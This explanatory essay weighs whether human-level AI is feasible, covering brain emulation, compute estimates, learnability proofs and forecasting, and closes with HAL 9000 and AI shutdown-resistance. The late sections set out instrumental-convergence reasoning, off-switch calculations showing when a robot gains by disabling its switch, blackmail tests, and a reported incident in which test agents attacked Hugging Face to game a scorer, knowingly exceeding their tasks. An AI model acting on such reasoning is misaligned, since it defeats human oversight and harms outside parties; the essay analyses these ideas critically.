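In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) draws on the Chinese room and Gödel to argue that neural networks can't lead to AGI at any scale because they are incapable of genuine understanding. That conclusion follows only if AGI requires understanding in addition to performance, which most definitions of AGI don't. Bui also outlines what a different kind of machine would need, so the argument is aimed at neural networks and doesn't rule out human-level AI in principle.

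### Where brain emulation stands

A working emulation of a human brain would settle much of this dispute. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how far away that is. It defines an emulation as a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, and a simulation as one that only matches the outputs. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. It could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

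Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, called a connectome, and recordings of its activity, from which researchers can infer how its cells respond. They must then combine both in a model and test it, preferably in a body. The table shows what they have achieved, and most of its figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recordings and models |
|---|---|---|---|
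| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten datasets | Recordings of about half the neurons; models that reproduce basic behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, with checking under way in 2025 | Recordings from about 80 per cent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, in both sexes | Whole-brain models that predict some activity in feeding and grooming |
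| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | A simulation of the whole cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Simplified simulations near human scale, as tests of the hardware |

In September 2026 an international team published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which the team can now compare with the female brain, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the map covers more than 166,000 neurons. Within days, people had posted videos in which the fly's brain supposedly played the video games Doom and Beat Saber.

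The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that nobody has uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber video said his system had trained heavily on one piece of music and couldn't play others, so it was hardly using what the fly saw. The company Eon Systems has made the more serious claim that it connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. But according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's published code was for a brain model that had appeared in *Nature* in 2024, and the company had not released the connection to the body, which was the new part.

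Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model is a faithful emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues attached the wiring of a roundworm to the simulated body of a fly. Because a worm has no legs, they trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of its motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked very much like a real fly, although it was biologically meaningless. The trained network had presumably learned to produce most of the walking itself. This lack of fidelity would not matter if the goal were only to make a simulated fly walk.

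Simulations of mammalian brains have advanced much further than maps of them. The mouse cortex in the table has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, as GEN's *Brain simulation* reports, and it ran on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so most of those connections must be estimates rather than copies of a particular mouse's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

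Brain mapping is getting cheaper. The first roundworm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The project lead for the 2025 report writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, whereas a 2023 estimate was billions of dollars and up to 17 years. He expects a human brain emulation within a few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Both estimates come from people who work on the project, and such people tend to be optimistic.

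A wiring map also usually leaves out how strongly neurons connect and which chemicals they use. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. No finished emulation yet supports the premise that a computer can calculate the relevant processes, so the premise rests on physics and on steady progress. The roundworm, which has about 300 neurons, would be a fair test. If researchers recorded every neuron, measured every connection and still couldn't reproduce the worm's behavior, they would have good reason to doubt the premise. They haven't collected those data, so the shortcomings of current models are weak evidence either way.

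### What an emulation would feel

The argument from the brain relies on a single example of human-level intelligence, and that example is humans, who get frightened, bored and fond of people. An accurate emulation of a brain would also copy the states that function as emotions. For example, if an emulated hiker saw a simulated bear while planning lunch, her attention would shift to the bear.

So the argument supports the possibility of human-level AI with functional emotions. Extending it to AI without them requires another premise, that engineers could remove the emotions, or build a mind that never had any, without losing the intelligence. Nothing in the original premises supports this, and patients like EVR are a reason to be careful about removing parts of a copied brain. The evolutionary argument has the same gap, because the only human-level intelligence that evolution has produced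 also has emotions.

Searle and Chalmers disagree about whether the emulated hiker would feel emotion. If Searle is right, she would run from the bear and feel nothing, so she would already be a human-level intelligence without felt emotion. On Chalmers's view she would be terrified, and anyone who wanted an unfeeling machine would need to show that the terror could be removed without losing her good judgment.

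Brain emulation may eventually provide some evidence about functional emotion. Most current models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how large groups of neurons respond and are closely linked to mood. Researchers could emulate a fly's brain with and without them. If the fly without them could still decide when to stop eating and escape, that would show that at least one small brain needs less of the chemistry of emotion than ours seems to.

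## Whether it can be built with available methods and resources

Even if human-level AI is possible in principle, it may not be achievable in practice. To build it, people would need a fast enough computer, abilities that a machine can learn in a reasonable time, and a method for teaching them.

### How much computing a brain does

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts about how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's tasks. He measured speed in operations per second, where an operation is one calculation on two numbers, such as an addition.

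The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the signals between neurons. A neuron sends a brief electrical spike to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses, and each arriving spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, and that a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to work out the effect of a spike. Multiplying the low figures together gives 10^13 operations a second, and the high figures give 10^17.

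The average spike rate is probably low because spikes use a lot of energy, although some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. By one estimate, an average of only 1.8 spikes a second in each neuron of the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The low figure of one operation per spike assumes that a computer only has to add the strength of the synapse to a running total. The high figure allows for complications, such as the way a spike's effect fades over several milliseconds.

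A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. A classic model of this takes about a million operations a second per neuron, or roughly 10^17 for the brain's 100 billion neurons, which is within the range. Some recent models of single cells take up to 10^10 operations a second, which would bring the total to 10^21 if every neuron needed such a model. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary at under 10 per cent.

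Other methods give a rough check on estimates of the brain's computing power. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with about 10^9 calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Physics also suggests an upper limit. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 10^22 bits a second.

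None of this gives the minimum a machine would need. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Someone might calculate that 100,000 bricks would certainly be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith's estimates also cover only what the brain does, not whether it is conscious, so they apply equally to a machine that feels nothing. Leaving out functional emotions probably wouldn't save much computing. He finds it plausible that ordinary signalling and learning account for most of the computing required, and that neuromodulators such as dopamine add comparatively little.

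By these estimates, fast enough computers already existed in 2020. A chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10^14 operations a second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10^17. But simulating a brain also takes a lot of memory. One researcher who did it didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

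### Thirty years of life and one training run

Training a network usually takes far more computing than using it. One image-recognition network needed about a billion times as many operations to train as to classify a single picture. A brain learns while it runs, so it makes sense to compare a training run with everything a brain does over many years.

Thirty years is about a billion seconds. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain would therefore do about 10^24 operations by the age of 30. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10^26, about 500 times as many. The answer depends heavily on which estimate of the brain is right:

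| Brain's operations per second | Total over 30 years | Operations for training Grok 4, compared with that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times as many |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as many |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as many |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | one two-thousandth as many |

At least one model, Grok 4, was trained with more computation than a person's brain uses in 30 years, unless the brain needs much more than Carlsmith expects. Yet Grok 4 could not do everything that a capable 30-year-old can. This suggests that the brain learns more from each operation, and that a better learning method might matter more than a bigger computer.

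The comparison is biased against the machine in one respect, because the table doesn't count the learning that evolution did. A baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which limits how much detail evolution can have passed on, but even a short recipe may take an enormous search to find, just as a short password may take years to guess. Language models have a head start too, since they learn from text that millions of people wrote after years of learning about the world.

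The figure of 500 makes a shortage of computing power a less convincing reason to think that developers can't produce an AGI, but it doesn't show that they have enough computing power to do so.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Building human-level AI requires finding the right program as well as having a fast enough computer. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, and people sometimes cite this as evidence that a network could match human behaviour. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject this reply to their claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their claim is doubtful, but the theorem is weak evidence about what people can build, because it proves that a suitable network exists without providing a way to find it.

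van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that finding one is hopeless. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they don't dispute that a suitable program exists. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to produce it by machine learning under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

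Dr Ingenia also has a very easy target. Her program must fit within some limit on its length, but it only has to pick human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. Her method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible. If she can't manage this, van Rooij and colleagues reason, real engineers with messy data can't either.

The proof connects her task to a puzzle about strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver must work out from examples which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with the size of the problem that large cases are out of reach. If each extra bit doubled the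 work, adding 100 bits would multiply it by about 10^30.

The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a learning method that works in a reasonable time.
2. Give it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If not, there almost certainly isn't one.
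5. This would solve Hirahara's puzzle in a reasonable time, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI can't be inevitable, and that any system people build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They argue that building each ability separately wouldn't help, because combining them would then be intractable. Drexler's collection of services would face the same problem. They call today's systems "decoys", which seem human only until somebody tests them rigorously.

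### Cats, chess moves and scrambled data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof applies it to strings and labels that need not have anything to do with people. Her method might fail on those and still work on human behaviour.

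The proof doesn't depend on the details of human behaviour, so the same reasoning would apply to anything else a program might learn. Guerzhoy uses the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The reasoning would imply that no program can learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of lorries, but a neural network learned to classify ImageNet pictures well in 2012. It would even imply that no program can learn the trivial task of separating bright pictures from dark ones.

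Some data are impossible to learn from in practice. If a good encryption program produced the labels, a learner without the key would do no better than chance. Human behaviour is much more regular. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and people who write English mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method can have a built-in preference for such regularities, as the networks that learned ImageNet had for patterns in images.

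Defenders of the proof could say that people sometimes behave like encryption programs, since anyone with a pencil and enough patience can encrypt a message by hand. Guerzhoy answers that the task may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps written on paper. If the examples leave out a secret key, a machine couldn't learn to predict the result, but neither could a person without the key, so the machine could still be at human level.

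Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. The proof's low target makes its conclusion even harder to believe, because language models already continue long human texts plausibly far more often than they would by chance. Van Rooij and colleagues might reply that this success can't extend to situations of real human complexity, but the proof doesn't establish where that success must end.

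The proof is also about imitating humans, which AGI doesn't require. AlphaZero never copied a human game, and a machine could run a school well while behaving very differently from a human head teacher.

Van Rooij and colleagues worry, in part, that psychologists will treat such machines as models of the human mind. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* likewise warns that AI researchers have a history of mistaking what they build for theories of cognition, or even for minds. This warning is sensible for psychologists, and it would still apply if somebody built an AGI.

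Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that a machine can learn every human ability from the available data and computing power. Nobody has shown this, so whether such a machine can be built depends on how well actual methods work.

### Whether current methods will get there

People who expect current methods to reach AGI mainly cite the steady improvement of AI systems. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, has kept rising. In METR's tests, the length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, the length would grow about tenfold, from a week of human work to ten weeks.

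AI companies also use their models to do part of the research behind the next models. This could speed up progress, but the work left to people limits the gain. If models did half of the research instantly and people did the other half at the old speed, the whole would still take half as long as before. A tenfold speed-up would require models to do nine-tenths of the work instantly, and the remaining tenth might well include choosing which questions to ask.

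Landgrebe and Smith reject rising test scores as evidence altogether. They repeat the common complaint that companies prepare their models for the tests, and they argue that some tests are badly made. Both problems affect many published scores, but they matter much less for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could have put the answer in the training data.

Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. One of his arguments compares the data a model gets from text with the data a child gets from sight. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of data, in text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun infers that text contains too little information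 about the physical world. He wants machines to learn from video how the world changes, and to plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

This is a good argument for using video, but people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, so most of that visual data can't be essential. Many models also learn from images now. LeCun's approach may still be better for robots, which have to predict what happens when they pick up a full cup.

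He has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each token has a small chance e of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in 10,000, this is about 37 per cent after 10,000 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 50,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake. Models that can finish a week's programming work must be correcting many of their errors, often after a failed test. The argument is stronger for work where mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, such as a legal dispute in which a bad decision only becomes obvious eight months later.

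Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is more optimistic about language models. He expects them to be an important part of an AGI, but thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary. He has said today's systems lack continual learning, the ability to learn from experience after training. He also wants better memory and long-term planning, and more consistency, since a model that wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad may still get an elementary problem wrong.

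LeCun now runs a company that is developing his alternative, and Hassabis runs one that sells language models, so neither is a neutral judge. Hassabis's view fits the evidence better. The systems of 2026 have passed several points at which LeCun's arguments suggested they would stall, but their abilities are still uneven, and poor memory is one of their clearest weaknesses.

### Learning without forgetting

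Developers could enable a model to learn continually by training it further on whatever it encounters at work. But the same parameters are involved in many skills, so changing them to store a new fact can damage an old ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. After they taught a model new facts in the ordinary way, its score on a test of other general knowledge fell by 89 per cent. They then tried a model with many separate memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. This model learned about as much, but its score on the general knowledge test fell by only 11 per cent.

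*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce forgetting without special memory slots. The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy sees an expert's demonstration of a task, and the student copy sees only the task. The student makes its own attempt, and training moves its token probabilities towards those the teacher would have given. Because the student practises on its own answers instead of copying the expert's wording, training disturbs its other abilities less. The model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones, and it learned the new skills better than with ordinary training on demonstrations.

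These results suggest that engineers can reduce catastrophic forgetting, and perhaps solve it. But the models are still far from learning as a person does over a year in a job. The researchers chose what the models should learn, whereas a new head teacher has to work out for herself which of the many remarks she hears in the corridor are worth remembering. The self-distillation method also needs demonstrations, and it works only if the copy of the model that acts as the teacher can already use them.

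Keeping notes might be enough for many jobs and is much easier to arrange. But GPT-6 Astra did considerably worse at unfamiliar games when it could carry forward only its notes, so a good deal of information seems to be lost in writing them. Nobody yet knows how much of that loss better note-taking could prevent.

### What confident dates are worth

Herbert Simon, who compared emotion to an interrupt, was one of the first researchers to say that human-level AI was near. In 1957, he said there were already "machines that think, that learn and create", and that in the "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Van Rooij and colleagues quote this as an early example of confusing what is possible with what is practical. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that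 people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

Both men were credible. Simon had helped write programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, which most people had considered signs of real intelligence. But he wrongly assumed that a machine that could do these things would soon do everything else people can do. Someone who expects AGI soon because a model has proved the Riemann hypothesis could be making the same mistake, although today's models can do a far wider range of work than Simon's programs could.

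In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they were writing, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to hold them to it for a while. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to older predictions that had already failed.

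Sceptics have also made poor predictions, especially in recent years. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no language model, not even a hypothetical "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In 2021, forecasters working with the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, to reach about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50 per cent.

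The sceptics were mostly wrong about particular tasks, while Simon and Minsky were wrong about when machines would be able to do everything, so neither side's errors offset the other's. Machines have passed one supposed barrier after another, which is good evidence that such barriers are easy to invent. But this record doesn't show how many real barriers remain, so it can't support a confident date for AGI any better than Simon's theorem-provers could.

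A prediction is more useful when it specifies what is missing, as Hassabis's does, because people can check it before the predicted date. If developers solve continual learning and their system still can't run a school after a year on the job, something else must have been missing.

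## HAL 9000 and harm without feeling

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and in Arthur C. Clarke's novels, kills four people while speaking in a soft, friendly voice. Viewers still disagree about whether HAL was frightened. That makes it hard to judge from HAL's example whether a machine that felt nothing might be safer than one with feelings because it could never hate anyone or panic.

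### The computer on the *Discovery*

HAL pilots the spacecraft *Discovery One* towards Jupiter and controls its life support. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three colleagues are in hibernation. HAL also recognises faces, chats about Bowman's drawings and beats Poole at chess. Marvin Minsky, who later doubted that a machine could be intelligent without emotions, advised Kubrick on the film.

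HAL predicts that a part of the ship's antenna will fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small pod where HAL can't hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. While Poole is outside replacing the part, HAL uses a pod to kill him. It then turns off the life support of the three sleeping men and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, telling him the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. (In the novel, HAL lets the ship's air out instead.) Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules one by one. HAL says it is afraid, gradually loses its mind and ends by singing "Daisy Bell".

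HAL's abilities are roughly as broad as a human's. It has no body, but it can operate doors and pods, and it does nearly every mental job on the ship at least as well as the astronauts. How capable it is overall is harder to judge. It beats an astronaut at chess, but Deep Blue beat the world champion, and the story gives little evidence of how quickly HAL learns.

HAL has emotion in several of the senses distinguished earlier. It clearly recognizes emotion, since it notices that Bowman is upset and suggests a stress pill. It also has goals, and it displays emotion in words, though hardly at all in its voice. It probably has functional emotion too, because the threat of disconnection changes all its priorities at once. The film leaves open whether HAL feels emotion. When a television interviewer asks whether HAL has genuine emotions, Bowman answers that it acts as if it does, because its makers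 wanted it to be easy to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

In *AI like HAL 9000 can never exist because real emotions aren't programmable*, Thierry (2018) treats the computer's plea as a sign that Clarke and Kubrick gave HAL emotions, and the argument starts from this reading. But HAL has just tried to kill the man who is now removing its memory. A machine that felt nothing would have just as good a reason to say it was afraid, if it thought this might make him stop.

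### Fear, pride or contradictory orders

One explanation is that HAL kills out of pride and fear. It boasts that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake, so the antenna error is humiliating, and it then learns that the astronauts may disconnect it. Clarke's first Odyssey novel partly supports this. In it, HAL regards disconnection as death because it has never slept and doesn't know that one can wake up again.

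Clarke himself attributes HAL's actions mainly to conflicting orders. HAL's makers built it for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment". For reasons of national security, officials then ordered it to hide from Bowman and Poole that the mission's true purpose was to investigate an alien object. HAL can't answer their questions accurately and keep the secret. If they are dead, it has nobody to deceive and can carry out the mission without breaking either order. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, identifies this contradiction as the cause.

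The second explanation needs no emotion. A planning program with those two orders could find the same solution without being told to kill anyone, if its designers left out the rule that the crew's lives matter more than either order because it seemed too obvious to mention. A person in HAL's position would probably ask to be released from one of the orders, or just tell the crew, because people assume that their employers would rather have a secret get out than have the crew killed.

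Clarke does say that the contradiction made HAL paranoid, so his account isn't free of emotional language. But the sequel has something like a controlled experiment. Chandra restarts HAL and tells it honestly that the *Discovery* will be destroyed if it helps the crew of another ship escape. HAL helps them. It presumably has whatever feelings it had before, and it again faces its own end, but this time nobody has ordered it to lie. Clarke invented this outcome, so it is evidence only about what he meant.

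In an earlier draft of the film, the computer was called Athena and was even less emotional. Athena stops Bowman from going out to recover the drifting antenna because a directive forbids leaving the ship unattended. The antenna drifts further away while he reprograms the computer. Athena isn't afraid or proud, but it endangers everybody on board by following one sensible rule.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to resist

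HAL's orders conflicted, but a machine with a single harmless goal could also have reasons to resist its owners. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless somebody explicitly counteracts those tendencies. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more chess, so being turned off is a very bad result by the standard of its goal. More computers and energy would let it play more or better chess, so it has a reason to take them, and nothing in its goal makes it consider who else needs them.

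Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. He wrote in Scientific American that nobody has to build self-preservation into such a machine, because it is "a logical consequence" of having a goal that the machine can't achieve once it is switched off. If there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch the robot off before it returns, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent. The gain is tiny, but a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has nothing to weigh against it.

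In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divides the argument into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and keeping one's present goals, would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

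Neither thesis mentions feelings, and Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people fill out their tax returns without having a drive to do so. They do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. A machine could likewise resist shutdown because being shut down would get in the way of its goals.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals an intelligent machine could have, not which goals developers will actually produce. A language model learns from human writing, so it is much more likely to pick up something like human aims than a goal such as counting grains of sand. Bostrom himself accepts that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. The thesis is therefore a poor forecast, but it is still a good answer to anyone who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent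 machine must be kind.

### A switch that the machine wants to keep

Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and that learn about them from people's behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a paper he co-wrote, analyses the idea with one robot and one person. The robot can disable its off switch, or leave it working and let the person decide whether to press it.

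Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, a person who knows whether the plan would do good or harm will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is harmful, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by its own standards if the switch works.

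The result changes if the robot is confident and the person is unreliable. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, and the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Going ahead is worth 9. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 8.5, because the person will stop a good plan more often than they catch a bad one. The robot now has a reason to disable the switch. HAL is in a similar position. It is sure that the mission matters and that only humans make mistakes, so it treats the astronauts' wish to disconnect it as a threat to the mission, when that wish should be evidence that something is wrong with HAL.

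The game also includes only one person. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critique of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) criticizes Russell for assuming that human interests are universal and free of conflict. That is a fair worry about applying the game to the *Discovery*, where officials on Earth wanted secrecy and the crew would have wanted the truth. A machine that deferred to human preferences would still have to determine whose preferences to follow.

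*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers another idea, an AI whose only goal is to be shut down. Its owners promise to shut it down if it does a reasonable job on some other task. While it is too weak to shut itself down, its best option is to do the work. If it became powerful enough to escape control, it could turn itself off. Conitzer says the idea needs more work, and one obvious problem is that such an AI might cause trouble to get someone to shut it down.

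### Whether real systems are so single-minded

Critics object that nobody has to build the kind of machine the argument describes. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) disputes Omohundro's picture of systems for which the goal always justifies the means. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) notes that Bostrom's defence of his thesis assumes final goals that are stable and override everything else. In Stone's *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (2025), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang told National Geographic that he didn't find the argument plausible "in the slightest". He suspects that people who fear such machines are projecting the values of start-up founders onto them.

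Omohundro replies that inconsistent goals are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until the petrol ran out. He argues that a machine able to improve itself would try to remove such inconsistencies, and would end up acting as if it maximised a single measure of value. He seems right that inconsistency can be wasteful, but a consistent agent need not be single-minded. It could rank having coffee above having none, and obeying an order to stop above both. The critics are therefore right that intelligence alone doesn't produce HAL. Fisher similarly argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that properly engineered self-preservation need not endanger people.

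The better reply is that, in practice, developers produce goals by rewarding a model for finishing tasks, not by writing the goals down in order of importance. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) suggests that these rewards may accidentally encourage the model to work around obstacles, including some of its instructions. Behaviour that looks like self-preservation could then be a by-product of training a model to finish tasks.

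The laboratory evidence for this comes from rather contrived situations. Researchers told a model that it was about to be shut down, or removed every acceptable way out, to provoke rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which introduced the email assistant that blackmails an executive, reported no such behaviour in real use at the time. In its tests, the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers that was "visceral enough to land with people". This doesn't make the results false, but the scenario was chosen partly because it was alarming.

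### What the agents were after in July 2026

A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents were trying to achieve.

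Some of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They still had to satisfy an automatic scorer, so they looked for a way to make it pass them. The agents attacked a real company, and METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers in the proper way, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

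This fits the instrumental argument well in one respect, because nothing in METR's account requires the agents to have been hostile towards Hugging Face or to have wanted power. They were trying to get a passing score, and the company looked like a place to find information about the scorer that would help. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway. They did damage even though Chiang is probably right that these systems don't share a founder's desire for growth at all costs.

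In another respect, the agents were less single-minded than Russell's robot. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments, because the results would help the others. Bostrom had expected something like this, since he thought software that can easily copy itself might care more about its goals continuing than about any particular copy surviving. Or the agents may have had no well-defined goal and simply learned to cooperate.

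When agents discovered other agents, their written reasoning often expressed great excitement. They may have had functional emotions that made them bolder, as the "desperate" pattern did for Claude in the blackmail tests, but METR's explanation doesn't depend on such emotions. That explanation is somewhat uncertain, since METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and delegated much of that work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

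### What people learn from fictional machines

Other fictional AIs include C-3PO, the anxious robot in *Star Wars*; Samantha, the assistant who falls in love in *Her*; and the murderous machines of *The Terminator*. The Royal Society's 2018 report on portrayals of AI argued that popular English-language stories tend to give AI a human form and to express either extreme hopes or extreme fears, which can distract the public from more ordinary problems.

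Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed the British public about eight common stories of what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful. Only one, that AI would make life easier, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of those surveyed thought that AI meant robots. The survey is good evidence that people are anxious about AI, but it can't separate the influence of films from that of news reports or worries about jobs.

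HAL probably misleads people most by making the danger seem to come from a machine's personality. Viewers watch a single machine turn against its crew and may conclude that an AI is safe until it becomes conscious or starts to sound sinister. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, told Stone that an AI wouldn't need self-awareness to threaten humanity. The ending is also reassuring, but real systems may be harder to stop. Bowman can stop HAL by pulling out modules because they are all in one room, whereas the July attack involved hundreds of agents at once.

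The film is better at showing how people lose control of a machine they depend on. The astronauts trust HAL because of its record, and let it control the doors and the air supply. They check that it can't hear them, but don't consider that it can read lips. They also don't know about its secret orders, so they have no way to understand its mistakes. Most engineers could learn more from these details than from HAL's plea at the end.

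### What models learn from fictional machines

Language models train on stories about HAL too, along with much other writing about dangerous AI. If a model learns from these what an AI typically does when somebody tries to switch it off, the stories could contribute to the same behaviour in the model.

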